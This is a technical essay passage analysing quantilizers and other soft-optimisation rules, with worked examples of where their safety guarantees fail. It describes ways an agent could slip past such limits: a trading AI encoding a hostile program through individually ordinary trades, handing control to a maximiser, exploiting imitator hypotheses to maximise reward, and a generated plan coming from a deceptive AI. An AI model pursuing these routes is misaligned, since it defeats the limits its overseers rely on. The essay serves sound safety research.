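Among strategies with the same largest ratio, a quantilizer has the highest expected score. The agent therefore does best by quantilizing, or by doing nothing if even the best quantilizer has a worst case below zero.

Designers can also use the game to choose q. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k is 2. The average score in the top band is 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed true value is 100 − 50q − 2/q.

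| Fraction kept, q | Average score | Limit on expected harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the base distribution) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 |
| 0.001 (same as a maximiser) | about 100 | 2,000 | about −1,900 |

The best choice is to keep the top fifth. The lowest score in that band and the guaranteed true value are both 80. They match because the guarantee behaves like an average of the scores in the band, after a fixed deduction for harm. Adding an action raises the guarantee if the action's score is above it, so the agent should widen the band until the next action's score is no higher than the guarantee.

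The best width depends on how much the designers trust the score. If k is 8, the agent should choose from the top 40%, and the guarantee falls to 60. If k is 50, the agent should imitate the base distribution. The average score of that distribution is also 50, so in the worst case all of its apparent value is error and the guarantee is zero. If k is above 50, the agent should do nothing.

This way of choosing q is very cautious. Designers with good reason to think that harm was spread evenly over the ranking would expect a harm of 2 at every width and would choose a much narrower band. Taylor's game is the right model only for designers who don't trust any estimate of how harm is spread.

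The game can be useful even if the world isn't hostile. Because of the optimiser's curse, the actions an agent rates highest can be harmful even if nobody intended them to be.

### Why a single fixed action has no such limit

A rule that always takes the same action gives that action a probability of 1, which is 1/p(a) times its base probability. The worst-case harm is therefore k/p(a). With 1,000 equally likely actions and k = 2, this is 2,000, whether the rule takes the action ranked 1st, 50th or 500th.

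The worst case for a fixed action also depends on how finely the actions are divided. If the list has a million equally likely actions instead of a thousand, the worst case rises to two million, even though the task and k are the same. The limit for a random draw from the top 5% is 40 for both lists.

When the actions form a continuum, always choosing the same action puts no limit on expected harm. For example, a farmer can choose any dose of fertiliser between 50 and 150 kilograms per hectare, and under a smooth base distribution each exact dose has probability zero. Carey proves that if a rule gives a positive probability to an action that has probability zero under the base distribution, its worst case is unlimited. That action's harm can be arbitrarily large because it adds nothing to the average harm under the base distribution.

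This also covers a common way to combine imitation with optimisation, which is to give each action credit both for its score and for resembling what people do, then take the action with the highest total. Carey points out that such a rule still picks a single action. When the actions form a continuum, its worst case is therefore as bad as a maximiser's, however much weight the designers give to imitation.

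The continuum result is less alarming than it sounds, because it requires harm that jumps at a single point. A dose of 103.7 kilograms would have to ruin the crop while 103.6 and 103.8 did no damage, but nearly equal doses of fertiliser have similar effects. Suppose the doses close to the chosen one have a total base probability of 1%, and each does at least half as much harm as the chosen dose. Then the harm of the chosen dose is at most 200 times k. This limit is ten times the one for a draw from the top 5%.

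For other kinds of action, similar actions can have very different effects. In a computer program, changing one character can turn a command that deletes temporary files into one that deletes everything. So the fact that similar programs are harmless is only weak evidence that the one the agent runs is harmless too.

Demski and Garrabrant use a heap of apples to illustrate the advantage of a random draw. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, someone who takes an apple at random will very likely get a good one. The person only needs to know that few of the apples are rotten, not that any particular apple is good. But someone who searches hard for the best apple by a flawed standard may end up choosing only among bad ones. For example, someone who looks for the strongest sweet smell may well pick an apple that has started to ferment.

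A fixed rule, such as always taking the apple at the front, avoids the problem with the flawed standard but fails whenever the rotten apple is at the front.

### Leaving the top and choosing at random

Unlike a maximiser, a quantilizer chooses at random and usually takes an action below the very top. The fixed-percentile rule also takes an action below the top, but not at random, so comparing the three shows what each difference contributes.

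Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions. Two of them have a harm of 1,000, and the rest are harmless, so k is 2. The quantilizer draws from the top 50 actions (5%), so the limit on its expected harm is 2/0.05, or 40. The fixed-percentile rule always takes the action at rank 50. Each entry in the table is the expected harm.

| Where the two harmful actions are | Maximiser (rank 1) | Always rank 50 | Random draw from the top 50 |
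|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Ranks 49 and 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 40 |
| At random within the top 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| At random among all 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Moving away from the top of the ranking reduces harm only if the harmful actions are concentrated there. If they are at the very top, the fixed-percentile rule causes no harm, while the quantilizer still takes a harmful action in one run out of 25. If they are at ranks 49 and 50, moving away from the top causes the harm, and the maximiser is the safe choice.

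The quantilizer isn't the safest choice in any row. But its expected harm never exceeds 40, wherever the two harmful actions are, while under each of the other rules it can reach 1,000. Randomising therefore helps only designers who don't know where in the band the harmful actions are.

Even then, choosing at random doesn't always help. In the third row, the designers have no idea which of the 50 actions are harmful, but all three rules have the same expected harm. The harmful actions are already placed at random among the ranks, so every rank is equally risky.

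Designers who trust their own probabilities for where the harm lies can always find a single action they expect to do at least as well as the random draw. The draw's expected true value is an average over the actions in the band, and at least one action must be as good as the average. The argument for randomising therefore applies to designers who don't trust such probabilities, for example because the search that produced the ranking may also have affected where the harm ended up.

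Designers could also leave out the top ten actions and draw at random from ranks 11 to 50. If the harmful actions are at ranks 1 and 2, the expected harm falls from 40 to zero. If they are at ranks 49 and 50, it rises from 40 to 50, because the agent now chooses among 40 actions instead of 50.

By the standard of Taylor's proof, leaving out the top ten is a mistake, because an agent that draws from ranks 1 to 40 has the same limit of 50 and a higher average score. The proof makes no assumption about which actions are harmful, so it gives no reason to suspect rank 1 more than rank 30. Designers who want to leave out the top ten must show, from what they know about the score, that harm is concentrated there.

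## When always taking the 95th-percentile action would be better

Designers can keep an agent away from the top of its ranking with simpler rules than a quantilizer. They can make the agent always take the action at a fixed rank, such as the 95th percentile, or draw at random from a band that leaves out the very top, such as the 90th to the 99th percentile. Either rule can beat a quantilizer if the designers know enough about the errors in the score.

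### Cutting off the top

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* suggested drawing actions from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the 90th to the 100th, because when two quantities are correlated, the things that are highest in one are seldom the highest in the other. Someone replied that this probably wouldn't help much, because in most cases the lower range would contain bad actions too.

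In another LessWrong thread, from May 2023, a user asked why quantilizers don't exclude the top-scoring actions, and why they choose at random at all. One commenter accepted always taking the 99th-percentile action for a job like stacking blocks, where good human work is enough and the main danger is a bizarre plan that happens to score even higher. The commenter rejected the rule for curing cancer, because the agent would have to do something that people hardly ever do. But any rule that stays close to human behaviour has that problem, including a quantilizer.

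AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about the risks of AI, says in *Would it help to cut off the top few percent of a quantilizer's distribution?* that such trimming would probably make a quantilizer-like system safer, but that nobody can prove this without many extra assumptions about the score or the base distribution.

A trimmed band still has a guarantee, though a slightly weaker one. Cutting the top 1% of all actions from the top tenth raises the limit on expected harm by a ninth. But if all the harm is in that 1%, the cut removes it. The trade is worthwhile for designers who have some reason to suspect the very top actions.

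Trimming also lowers the average score, so extra harm at the top isn't enough to justify it. Removing the top 1% raises the band's average true value only if the removed actions have a lower average true value than the rest. If they score 20 points more than the others but do 10 points more harm, the designers should keep them.

### When the score gets less reliable towards the top

Trimming can be the right choice even for designers who prepare for the worst case. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) changed what the designers know in Taylor's game, where an imagined opponent chooses the true values. Taylor's designers know only the average size of the errors in the score. Gillen's agent has a probability density over the possible true values of each action, and a limit on how badly these predictions fit the truth, averaged over the base distribution.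 Developers can estimate such a limit by testing the predictions on examples held back from training.

With Taylor's kind of limit, the agent's best strategy is always a quantilizer, but with Gillen's it sometimes leaves out the highest-ranked actions because their estimates are too noisy.

This is because Gillen measures fit by the logarithm of the density that the agent gave to the true value, which penalizes large misses less where the agent predicted a wide range. If the prediction is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a true value that is d below the centre uses up d²/(2σ²) of the opponent's allowance. A miss of 3 points uses up 4.5 units when σ is 1, but only 0.5 when σ is 3. So the opponent can ruin a high-scoring action using little of its allowance if the agent was unsure about that action.

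A simpler model than Gillen's has the same effect. It has 1,000 equally likely actions, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. The designers trust the score up to 90. For every point above 90, they allow for an extra 5 points of harm, so an action that scores 100 might be worth only 50. They also allow for other harm anywhere in the ranking, averaging at most 2 points per action. The table gives the true value that each rule guarantees.

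| Rule | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|
| Draw from the top fifth (scores 80 to 100) | 67.5 |
| Draw from scores 70 to 100, the best band without trimming | 70.0 |
| Draw from scores 72 to 94.5, the best band of all | 72.1 |
| Always take the action that scores 90 | −1,910 |

The best rule leaves out the top 5.5% but still draws at random. Always taking the action that scores 90 avoids the unreliable region, but it has the worst guarantee, because all the other harm might be in that one action.

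Gillen's model seems to behave the same way. A commenter on the post argued informally that the best strategy is always to draw from part of the base distribution in proportion to its probabilities. Gillen agreed, and described the result as quantilizing by guaranteed value instead of by score. His result therefore supports trimmed bands but not the fixed-percentile rule.

It also doesn't show how often trimming is right. Gillen found the trimmed solutions by solving toy examples numerically, with an invented limit on the errors that was more than ten times their actual average. Another commenter objected that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so what matters is which problem the designers face. Gillen replied that his problem is the right one, and that designers can measure the limit instead of guessing it. This only partly answers the objection,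 because test data can show how well the predictions fit on average, but the agent will trim the right actions only if those are the ones it is unsure about.

### Why settled beliefs favour a single action

The best argument for always taking the same action comes from decision theory. If the designers have one settled probability distribution over how much harm each action does, some single action is always at least as good as a random draw, because the draw's expected value is the average of the expected values of the actions in it. If three actions have expected true values of 10, 20 and 60, an even draw has an expected value of 30, while always taking the third gives 60. Randomising does as well as the best single action only when all the actions in the draw are tied for best.

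To find that action, the agent has to estimate each action's true value from its score. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, described the method in *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023). The agent starts with one distribution for the true values and another for the errors in the scores. If an action scores u, the probability that its true value is v is proportional to the probability of v multiplied by the probability of an error of u − v. Averaging v over these probabilities gives the expected true value at that score, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected true value.

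Sometimes the best action ranks well below the top. In *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?* (2023), Eric Neyman imagines a government that tests two thousand health treatments. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each trial adds noise. If every trial is equally noisy, the treatment with the best result is still the best choice, as in the earlier example of the optimiser's curse.

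Neyman then lets the amount of noise vary from trial to trial, without telling the reader which trials are noisy, so a very high result mostly indicates a noisy trial. In his version with log-normally distributed noise, expected quality peaks at 0.57 for a result of about 2.8 and falls for higher results. Someone who believes this model should pick a treatment with a result near 2.8, even when others have better results, rather than draw at random from the top few per cent.

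This supports a fixed pick, but not the 95th percentile in particular. The AI Safety Camp team built an example, called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", in which the errors form several clusters, so expected true value rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases. The 95th percentile could then fall in a trough, and the agent could do better at the 80th or the 97th. The decision-theoretic argument requires designers to calculate which percentile is best, so it doesn't justify picking the 95th because it sounds moderate.

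The calculation depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. The AI Safety Camp team concluded that maximising expected true value is the best policy for an agent with ideal beliefs, but that real agents won't have them. Good actions often lie where the designers have little data, so the agent has to rely on prior assumptions about how reliable the score is there. The corrected score is then a new stand-in with its own errors, and the optimiser's curse applies to it too. The team suspected that adding beliefs about the beliefs would only recreate the same problem one level up.

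Designers who don't trust any single distribution can still gain from randomising. Suppose two actions both score 50, but one of them has a harm of 100 and the designers don't know which. In the worst case, choosing either action is worth −50, but a coin toss between them is worth 0 on average.

A sceptic can answer that once the coin lands, the agent takes one particular action, and the worst case for that action is again −50. The guarantee applies only to the decision to toss the coin. That is enough for designers who use the worst case to choose a policy before anyone runs the agent, but not for designers who want assurance about the action the agent is about to take.

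### Thin and thick tails

Whether the best action has the highest score or a lower one depends largely on how common very large errors in the score are. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) treated the score as the sum of the true value and an independent error, and asked what happens to the true value as an agent requires higher and higher scores.

Large errors are rare if the distribution has a light tail. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. A heavy tail falls off much more slowly. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², then 64% of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 64% of those above 400 are also above 500. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every positive t, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit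 as x increases.

When both the true value and the error have normal distributions, a very high score usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error, because two moderate values are much more likely than one extreme value. When the error has a heavy tail and the true value doesn't, the most likely explanation for a very high score is an enormous error on an ordinary action. According to *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024), the critical condition is how fast the tail of the true value's distribution declines relative to the tail of the error's.

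Thomas and Kwa's follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), proves two results about how the average true value of all actions scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

- If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to that of the base distribution. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailedness.)
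- If the tail of the error is lighter than an exponential, the average grows without limit, as long as there is no upper limit on the true values themselves.

These results apply directly to quantilizers, because a quantilizer draws at random from everything above a threshold. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, say that the set-up could describe an agent that takes random acceptable actions. If the errors are heavy-tailed, narrowing the band the agent draws from eventually loses everything it gained by ranking its actions. The best actions are then somewhere in the middle, and trimming the top ones helps. With normally distributed errors, the top actions are the best, so trimming them is a waste.

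The word "catastrophic" may overstate the problem. Thomas and Kwa also show that if the error is independent of the true value, selecting for a high score never gives a worse average than choosing at random from the base distribution, so at worst a heavy tail makes the ranking useless.

The ranking is harmful only if the error depends on the true value. Thomas and Kwa accept that it usually will, for example because complicated plans have larger effects and are also harder to judge. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence and studied two cases. In the first, true value and error are correlated, both are normally distributed, and the true value varies more. Expected true value keeps rising with the score, just as it does without the correlation.

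Their other case combines a heavy-tailed error with a true value that can't fall below zero, and the largest errors tend to occur on the worst actions. Expected true value falls towards zero as the score rises and, surprisingly, falls faster when the error has a thinner tail. With one setting of the model, actions that score above 10 have an expected true value of roughly 1/100, and a thinner tail lowers this to about 1/1,000. So to judge the danger, designers need to know which actions the score overrates as well as how thick the tail is.

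### A worked example

An example with simple errors lets us compare the rules directly. The actions' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals the true value for 99% of actions and is 6 points too high for the other 1%, whatever their true value.

An action that scores s is therefore worth either s or s − 6. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that it is one of the overrated actions are

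(0.01/0.99) × e^(6s − 18).

The odds that an action is overrated are about 1 to 2,000 at a score of 2.5, about 1 to 30 at 3.2, and 4 to 1 in favour at 4. The action's expected true value is its score minus 6 times the probability that it is overrated. This value rises to 3.0 at a score of about 3.2, roughly the 98.9th percentile, and then falls to −0.8 at a score of 4.

It rises again at extremely high scores, because even an overrated action is worth 3.5 if it scores 9.5. Thomas and Kwa's second result predicts this, since the errors here can't exceed 6. But only about one action in 74,000 scores above 9, so the result about the limit doesn't help with a list of ordinary length.

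If the designers know all this, they should always take the action that scores about 3.2. The 95th-percentile action scores 1.75 and is almost certainly worth that much. A random draw from the top 5% is also worth about 1.7, because a fifth of the actions in that band are overrated and have an average true value of 0, while the rest average about 2.2. The maximiser does nearly as well on a list of 1,000 actions, where it takes the best of about ten overrated actions, worth 1.5 on average.

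The ranking of the rules changes if the designers are wrong about the errors. Each row of the table assumes different actual errors but applies the same rules. Each entry is an expected true value.

| Actions that the score overrates | Action scoring 3.2 | 98.9th percentile | 95th percentile | Random, top 5% | Random, 95th to 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, by 6 points (as believed) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
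| 1%, by 4 points | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2%, by 6 points | 2.8 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6%, by 6 points | 2.2 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The action that scores 3.2 loses two thirds of its value if the error is 4 points instead of 6, because more than half of the actions with that score are then overrated. Fixing the rank instead of the score protects against misjudging the size of the error, but not against misjudging how many actions are overrated. If the score overrates 2% of actions instead of 1%, the 98.9th percentile falls in the middle of the overrated group.

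The 95th percentile is a more robust choice than either. In the first three rows it does at least as well as the random draw from the top 5%. It fails only when the overrated actions make up more than 5% of the list, as in the last row, where it picks one of the worst of them. The random draw is not the best rule in any row, but its result is never worse than 0.3. Trimming the top 1% helps in the first three rows and hurts in the last, where it removes the best of the overrated actions.

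Designers could correct some of these mistakes by looking at the scores. On a long list, the overrated actions would form a visible cluster around 6 or around 4, and the designers could count them. But they couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the actions in the cluster were overrated or excellent, and if the actions were excellent, the designers should choose from them.

In this example, capping the score is a poor substitute for trimming. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's proposal for a later AI Safety Camp project, would approximate a quantilizer by smoothly capping the score at a threshold, so that an agent has no reason to prefer an action far above the threshold to one that just reaches it. But the actions far above it still qualify. If the threshold is 3.2, about 94% of the qualifying actions are overrated, and a random one is worth only 0.2 on average, although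 an action that scores exactly 3.2 is worth 3.0.

### Using the same rule many times

If the agent does the same job many times rather than once, always taking the same action has an advantage that expected values don't capture. Suppose the top band contains 50 equally likely actions, one of which is disastrous, and the designers don't know which. Over 100 runs, an agent that always takes the same action has a 2% chance of taking the disastrous one, while an agent that draws afresh each time has an 87% chance of taking it at least once.

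The expected number of disasters is two in both cases. The fixed pick has a 2% chance of causing 100 disasters and a 98% chance of causing none, while random draws spread the disasters out. The fixed pick is far safer if the first disaster can't be undone. It is safer still if the designers would notice the first disaster and switch the agent off, because a pick that has worked once will probably keep working. The random draw is better when many copies of the agent act at once and society could absorb a few simultaneous failures but not a hundred.

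Always taking the action at a fixed percentile is less reassuring when the choices are steps in one long plan. If the agent takes the 99th-percentile step 100 times, each step looks like something a capable person might do. But if a person chose each step independently, the chance of doing at least that well at all 100 would be 1 in 10^200. The finished plan is therefore far outside the base distribution, and the designers' evidence about which human plans are safe no longer applies to it. Drawing each step at random from the top 1% has the same problem.

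## Assumptions on which the guarantee fails

The proof that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most k/q is short and rarely disputed, but critics question whether real agents meet its conditions. Actions drawn from the base distribution have to do little harm on average, candidate actions have to keep their probabilities from that distribution, the agent has to make one choice instead of many, and the score must never be too low. If one of these conditions fails, the limit on expected harm can become too large to be useful, or there can be no limit at all.

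### When ordinary behaviour isn't safe

A quantilizer can multiply the harm already in its base distribution by up to 1/q. If ordinary attempts at a task end in disaster one time in 20 and q is 0.05, the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.05/0.05, or 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions are supposed to come from and how designers would estimate the average error.

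Ordinary behaviour may also do more harm than anyone notices. Taylor raised the problem of butterfly effects in 2015. Someone who leaves home a minute late might, through a long chain of accidents, cause a war or prevent one. People can't predict which, so the good and bad effects of their choices roughly cancel, but a superintelligent agent might be able to predict those effects.

Suppose half of all ordinary actions have remote effects worth 1,000, the other half have remote effects worth −1,000, and the score leaves these effects out. When an AI imitates people, these effects average zero. But the events that lead to extra digits of pi might tend to be bad, for example because wars speed up the building of computers. If every action in the top band the quantilizer chooses from has bad effects, no good effects offset the harm, and the quantilizer does 1,000 worse than its score indicates.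 MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

The best reply to this worry is that it requires a link between how actions are ranked and their remote effects. If the two are unrelated, the remote effects cancel out among the top-ranked actions just as they do among the rest. An agent that can't foresee remote effects can't rank actions by them, so the worry applies mainly to agents that predict the distant future much better than people do.

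### When a trained model supplies the candidates

In practice the base distribution would probably be a trained model. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers using a generative model for this, such as a language model trained to continue human text. The designers would prompt it to describe how a good person would attempt the task, draw several answers and keep one of the best.

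Jermyn points out that the prompt might produce the plan of someone who only thinks they are good. A single sampled plan is no more capable than a random person's, so it is unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing many answers and keeping the best gives more capable plans, but these are less typical of the people in the data. For example, the model might play a biologist more brilliant than any who has lived, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

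Jermyn concludes that quantilizing doesn't make generative models much more useful for safety. One commenter replied that this was never the aim, and that a quantilizer is supposed to be safer than agents that don't use a generative model at all, when the training data really are safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. The reply seems right, but designers still have to show that the data are safe.

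A very accurate model of a person creates a different problem. If it predicts one action with 99% confidence, all the other actions share the remaining 1%. Suppose they all score higher than the predicted one. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 then takes the predicted action 90% of the time and one of the others 10% of the time, and the probabilities of those others may reflect the model's mistakes more than anything the person would do. Designers can get a wider range of real behaviour by modelling many different people, but the model will still have the least information about the rarest actions.

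### Why an imitator may allow what people never do

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an ideal learner has this problem. The paper studies agents trained to earn reward while keeping their KL divergence from an imitator small. The imitator is a Bayesian model of trusted people. It includes every computable hypothesis about their behavior and gives more weight to those that a short program can express.

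For every hypothesis about the people, there is a rival that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before. From then on, the rival predicts that the people will do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. Both hypotheses fit the existing data equally well. The rival's program is longer, because it also has to describe the reward, the event and the level of reward to aim for, and each extra bit halves its weight.

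If the description takes 20 extra bits, the alternatives have at least about a millionth of the total weight. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence of about 20 bits, however long it continues, even if the people would never behave that way.

More data helps little. It rules out a rival only if the rival's triggering event has already happened, so the remaining events become more complicated as the record grows. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

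Their theorem concerns KL divergence, but the same weight matters to a quantilizer that chooses among complete ways of behaving. In the example with 20 bits, a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth would adopt the reward-maximising behaviour at most about once in 100,000 runs. If it drew from the top millionth, it could adopt that behaviour in nearly every run. The cap on probabilities would still hold relative to the imitator, but it would set no limit relative to the people, whose probability of behaving this way is zero.

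A small experiment supports part of the argument. Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral supplied both the base distribution and the student. With a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (natural-logarithm units), the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence.

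This doesn't show that a quantilizer with a wide band would fail in the same way. A draw from the top tenth uses only 2.3 nats, and a quantilizer would have to draw from the top 1 in 22,000 to use ten. Silence also happened to be both simple and well rewarded in the experiment, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

One proposal is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses gives. If three hypotheses put an action at 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, the true description of the people is always among the plausible hypotheses. When it is, the imitator is no more likely than the people to take any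 given action, so a cap relative to the imitator is also a cap relative to the people.

This would restore the guarantee, but nobody has a practical way to compute it. The agent would also have to stop and ask when its hypotheses disagree, although such requests become rare in the long run.

### Could copies of one bad plan fill the band?

A superintelligence can't fill a quantilizer's top band with trivial variations on one dangerous plan, as one commenter worried it could. The candidates come from the base distribution, not from the optimiser, and the variations split the original plan's probability among them.

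But designers can lose this protection through a seemingly harmless change, such as deleting duplicate answers before the random draw. Suppose they draw 10,000 answers from a model, and the top 1,000 consist of 990 identical copies of a safe plan and ten differently worded versions of a dangerous one. A random draw from the 1,000 picks the dangerous plan 1% of the time. If the designers delete duplicates first, 11 entries remain and ten of them are dangerous, so the chance rises to 91%.

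Drawing evenly from a list of possible outcomes, as in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, has the same flaw. The protection also fails if the model behind the base distribution has learned to optimise for high scores, because the candidates then come from an optimiser and their frequencies no longer match how often people would choose them.

### Many choices instead of one

If an agent makes ten separate draws from the top tenth, it can make a particular sequence of ten actions ten billion times as likely, whereas a single draw can make an action at most ten times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

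Taylor illustrated this with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1, which becomes its score. The base distribution is uniform, and q is one eighth. If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers always fall between 0.875 and 1. Under the base distribution, both numbers are that high one time in 64, so any harm that occurs only in that case becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead ranks pairs of numbers by their sum and draws from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, no pair becomes more than eight times as likely.

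The joint method gives up some score, as the table shows. It includes separate draws from wider bands for a fair comparison.

| How the agent plays | Most that it can multiply harm by | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the base distribution | 1 | 1.00 |
| Top eighth of pairs | 8 | 1.67 |
| Top 35.4% in each game | 8 | 1.65 |
| Top eighth in each game | 64 | 1.88 |

With the same limit on harm, ranking pairs does slightly better than ranking each game separately. But ranking whole sequences soon becomes impractical, because the agent needs a base distribution over complete plans and has to find plans in the top band. Separate draws avoid this but leave little room to optimise. To keep the overall limit at ten, an agent that makes ten separate draws has to draw from the top 79% of its options each time, and one that makes 100 has to draw from the top 98%.

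The problem is much smaller if the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each choice. Separate draws from the top tenth then cause at most ten times as much total harm as the same number of draws from the base distribution, however many draws there are.

Taylor warned that this assumption can be dangerous, and gave an example. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and under the base distribution each is equally likely. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI could use its trades to write the code of a hostile AI. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as usual, so a rule that only limits how unusual each trade can be would allow this, even though the whole sequence would be practically impossible under the base distribution.

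Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about language models, which choose one short piece of text at a time. They advise developers to limit the total KL divergence over a conversation instead of the average per piece. When they made conversations longer but kept the total limit the same, the teacher's silences were at least as frequent as before, and they were more frequent under the higher of the two limits.

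Kosoy's *quantilal control* offers a repair for agents that move through a finite set of situations, called states. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty, which is never negative. Kosoy's method compares how much time the agent spends in each state with how much time a trusted way of acting, the reference policy, spends there. Later time can count for less. The agent then maximises

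expected reward − η × (largest ratio between the two shares of time),

where η is the average penalty that the designers allow for under the reference policy.

Suppose the people who drive a warehouse robot spend 2% of their time in an aisle stacked with glass. If the robot's share of time in any state is at most 3 times theirs, it spends at most 6% of its time in that aisle, and its average penalty is at most three times theirs. This limit no longer grows with each choice, so it is the same for a shift of ten moves or ten thousand. The robot also never enters a state that the reference policy, here the human drivers' behavior, never reaches.

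Like an ordinary quantilizer, the best policy generally has to make some random choices, but it is no longer equivalent to drawing from a top band of actions. Kosoy first gave an algorithm that approximates this policy to any desired accuracy. The follow-up *computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find it exactly by linear programming, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints.

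The repair relies on the assumption that each penalty depends only on the current state. Taylor's share-trading example breaks this assumption, since the harm depends on the whole history of trades. Designers could include the history in the state, but a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible histories, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states would be too slow to use. The method suits tasks where a fairly short list of states can capture everything that might make an action harmful.

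An agent that makes many choices might also stop being a quantilizer. Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its design when it improves itself or builds new agents. A single handover of control to a maximiser is enough to end the protection. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a handover, the chance of at least one over 100,000 decisions is 63%.

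### When the score can be too low

A quantilizer's guarantee weakens if the score can be too low by a limited amount. Carey also finds that if the score can be too low by any amount, quantilizing can be worse than both methods it is meant to improve on.

If an action can be better than its score by any amount but worse by at most c, the maximiser is guaranteed the highest score minus c. An imitator is guaranteed the average score minus k, where k is now the average overstatement after subtracting underestimates. A quantilizer is guaranteed only the average score in its band minus c, which is no better than the maximiser's guarantee, because a large enough underestimate of one action outside the band can offset an overstatement of c for every action inside it.

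The table uses 1,000 equally likely actions with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k = 2. Each entry is the guaranteed true value.

| Rule | Harm at most 30 | Harm at most 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 70 | 20 |
| Draw from the top tenth | 65 | 15 |
| Draw from the top half | 45 | −5 |
| Imitate | 48 | 48 |

The designers should maximise if no action can be very harmful, and imitate otherwise. Carey states the optimality theorem too strongly. As worded, it would put every rule's guarantee below those of both maximising and imitating, even for those two rules. The proof shows only that no rule has a better guarantee than the better of the two.

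If the errors have no limit in either direction, imitating people is the only rule with any guarantee. Any other rule takes some action more often than people do and another less often. Suppose people take actions A and B 10% of the time each, while the agent takes A 20% of the time and never takes B. If A has a harm of a million and B is a million better than its score, people lose nothing on average, but the agent loses 200,000. The agent's average loss grows without limit as both errors grow.

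Designers can again escape the butterfly problem by limiting the average size of the errors in both directions. That may be realistic for routine work with well-understood effects. But if ordinary actions have remote effects worth 1,000 in either direction, the average error is also 1,000. The guarantee would then be valid but too weak to use, because it would only limit the average error of a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth to 10,000.

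### Tasks that no ordinary person could do

Even if every assumption holds, a quantilizer can make success at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For an even chance of success, q can be at most twice the chance that an ordinary attempt succeeds. The table shows what this implies if an ordinary attempt causes a disaster one time in a billion.

| Chance that an ordinary attempt succeeds | Largest q for an even chance of success | Limit on the chance of disaster |
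|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000002 | 1 in 2 |

Whether a narrow band is dangerous therefore depends on how much likelier ordinary people are to succeed at the task than to cause a disaster. Success is far more likely when the task is to find a slightly better way to schedule deliveries. If no person has ever come close to doing the task, nobody could measure either probability, and the successful plans might include many of the disastrous ones.

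MIRI suggests a partial solution called targeted impact, in which designers require the agent to have little effect in a restricted domain but leave it freer elsewhere. Jermyn was unsure how this would work. Designers could also split a hard task into ordinary steps, but this brings back the problem of repeated choices. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own proposal, which they expect to give only decently superhuman performance.

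Sampling from very narrow bands also takes too much computation. One alternative is to train the agent against a second system that predicts whether each action came from the agent or from the base distribution. This could make a search practical, but it would protect only against harms that the second system could learn to recognise.

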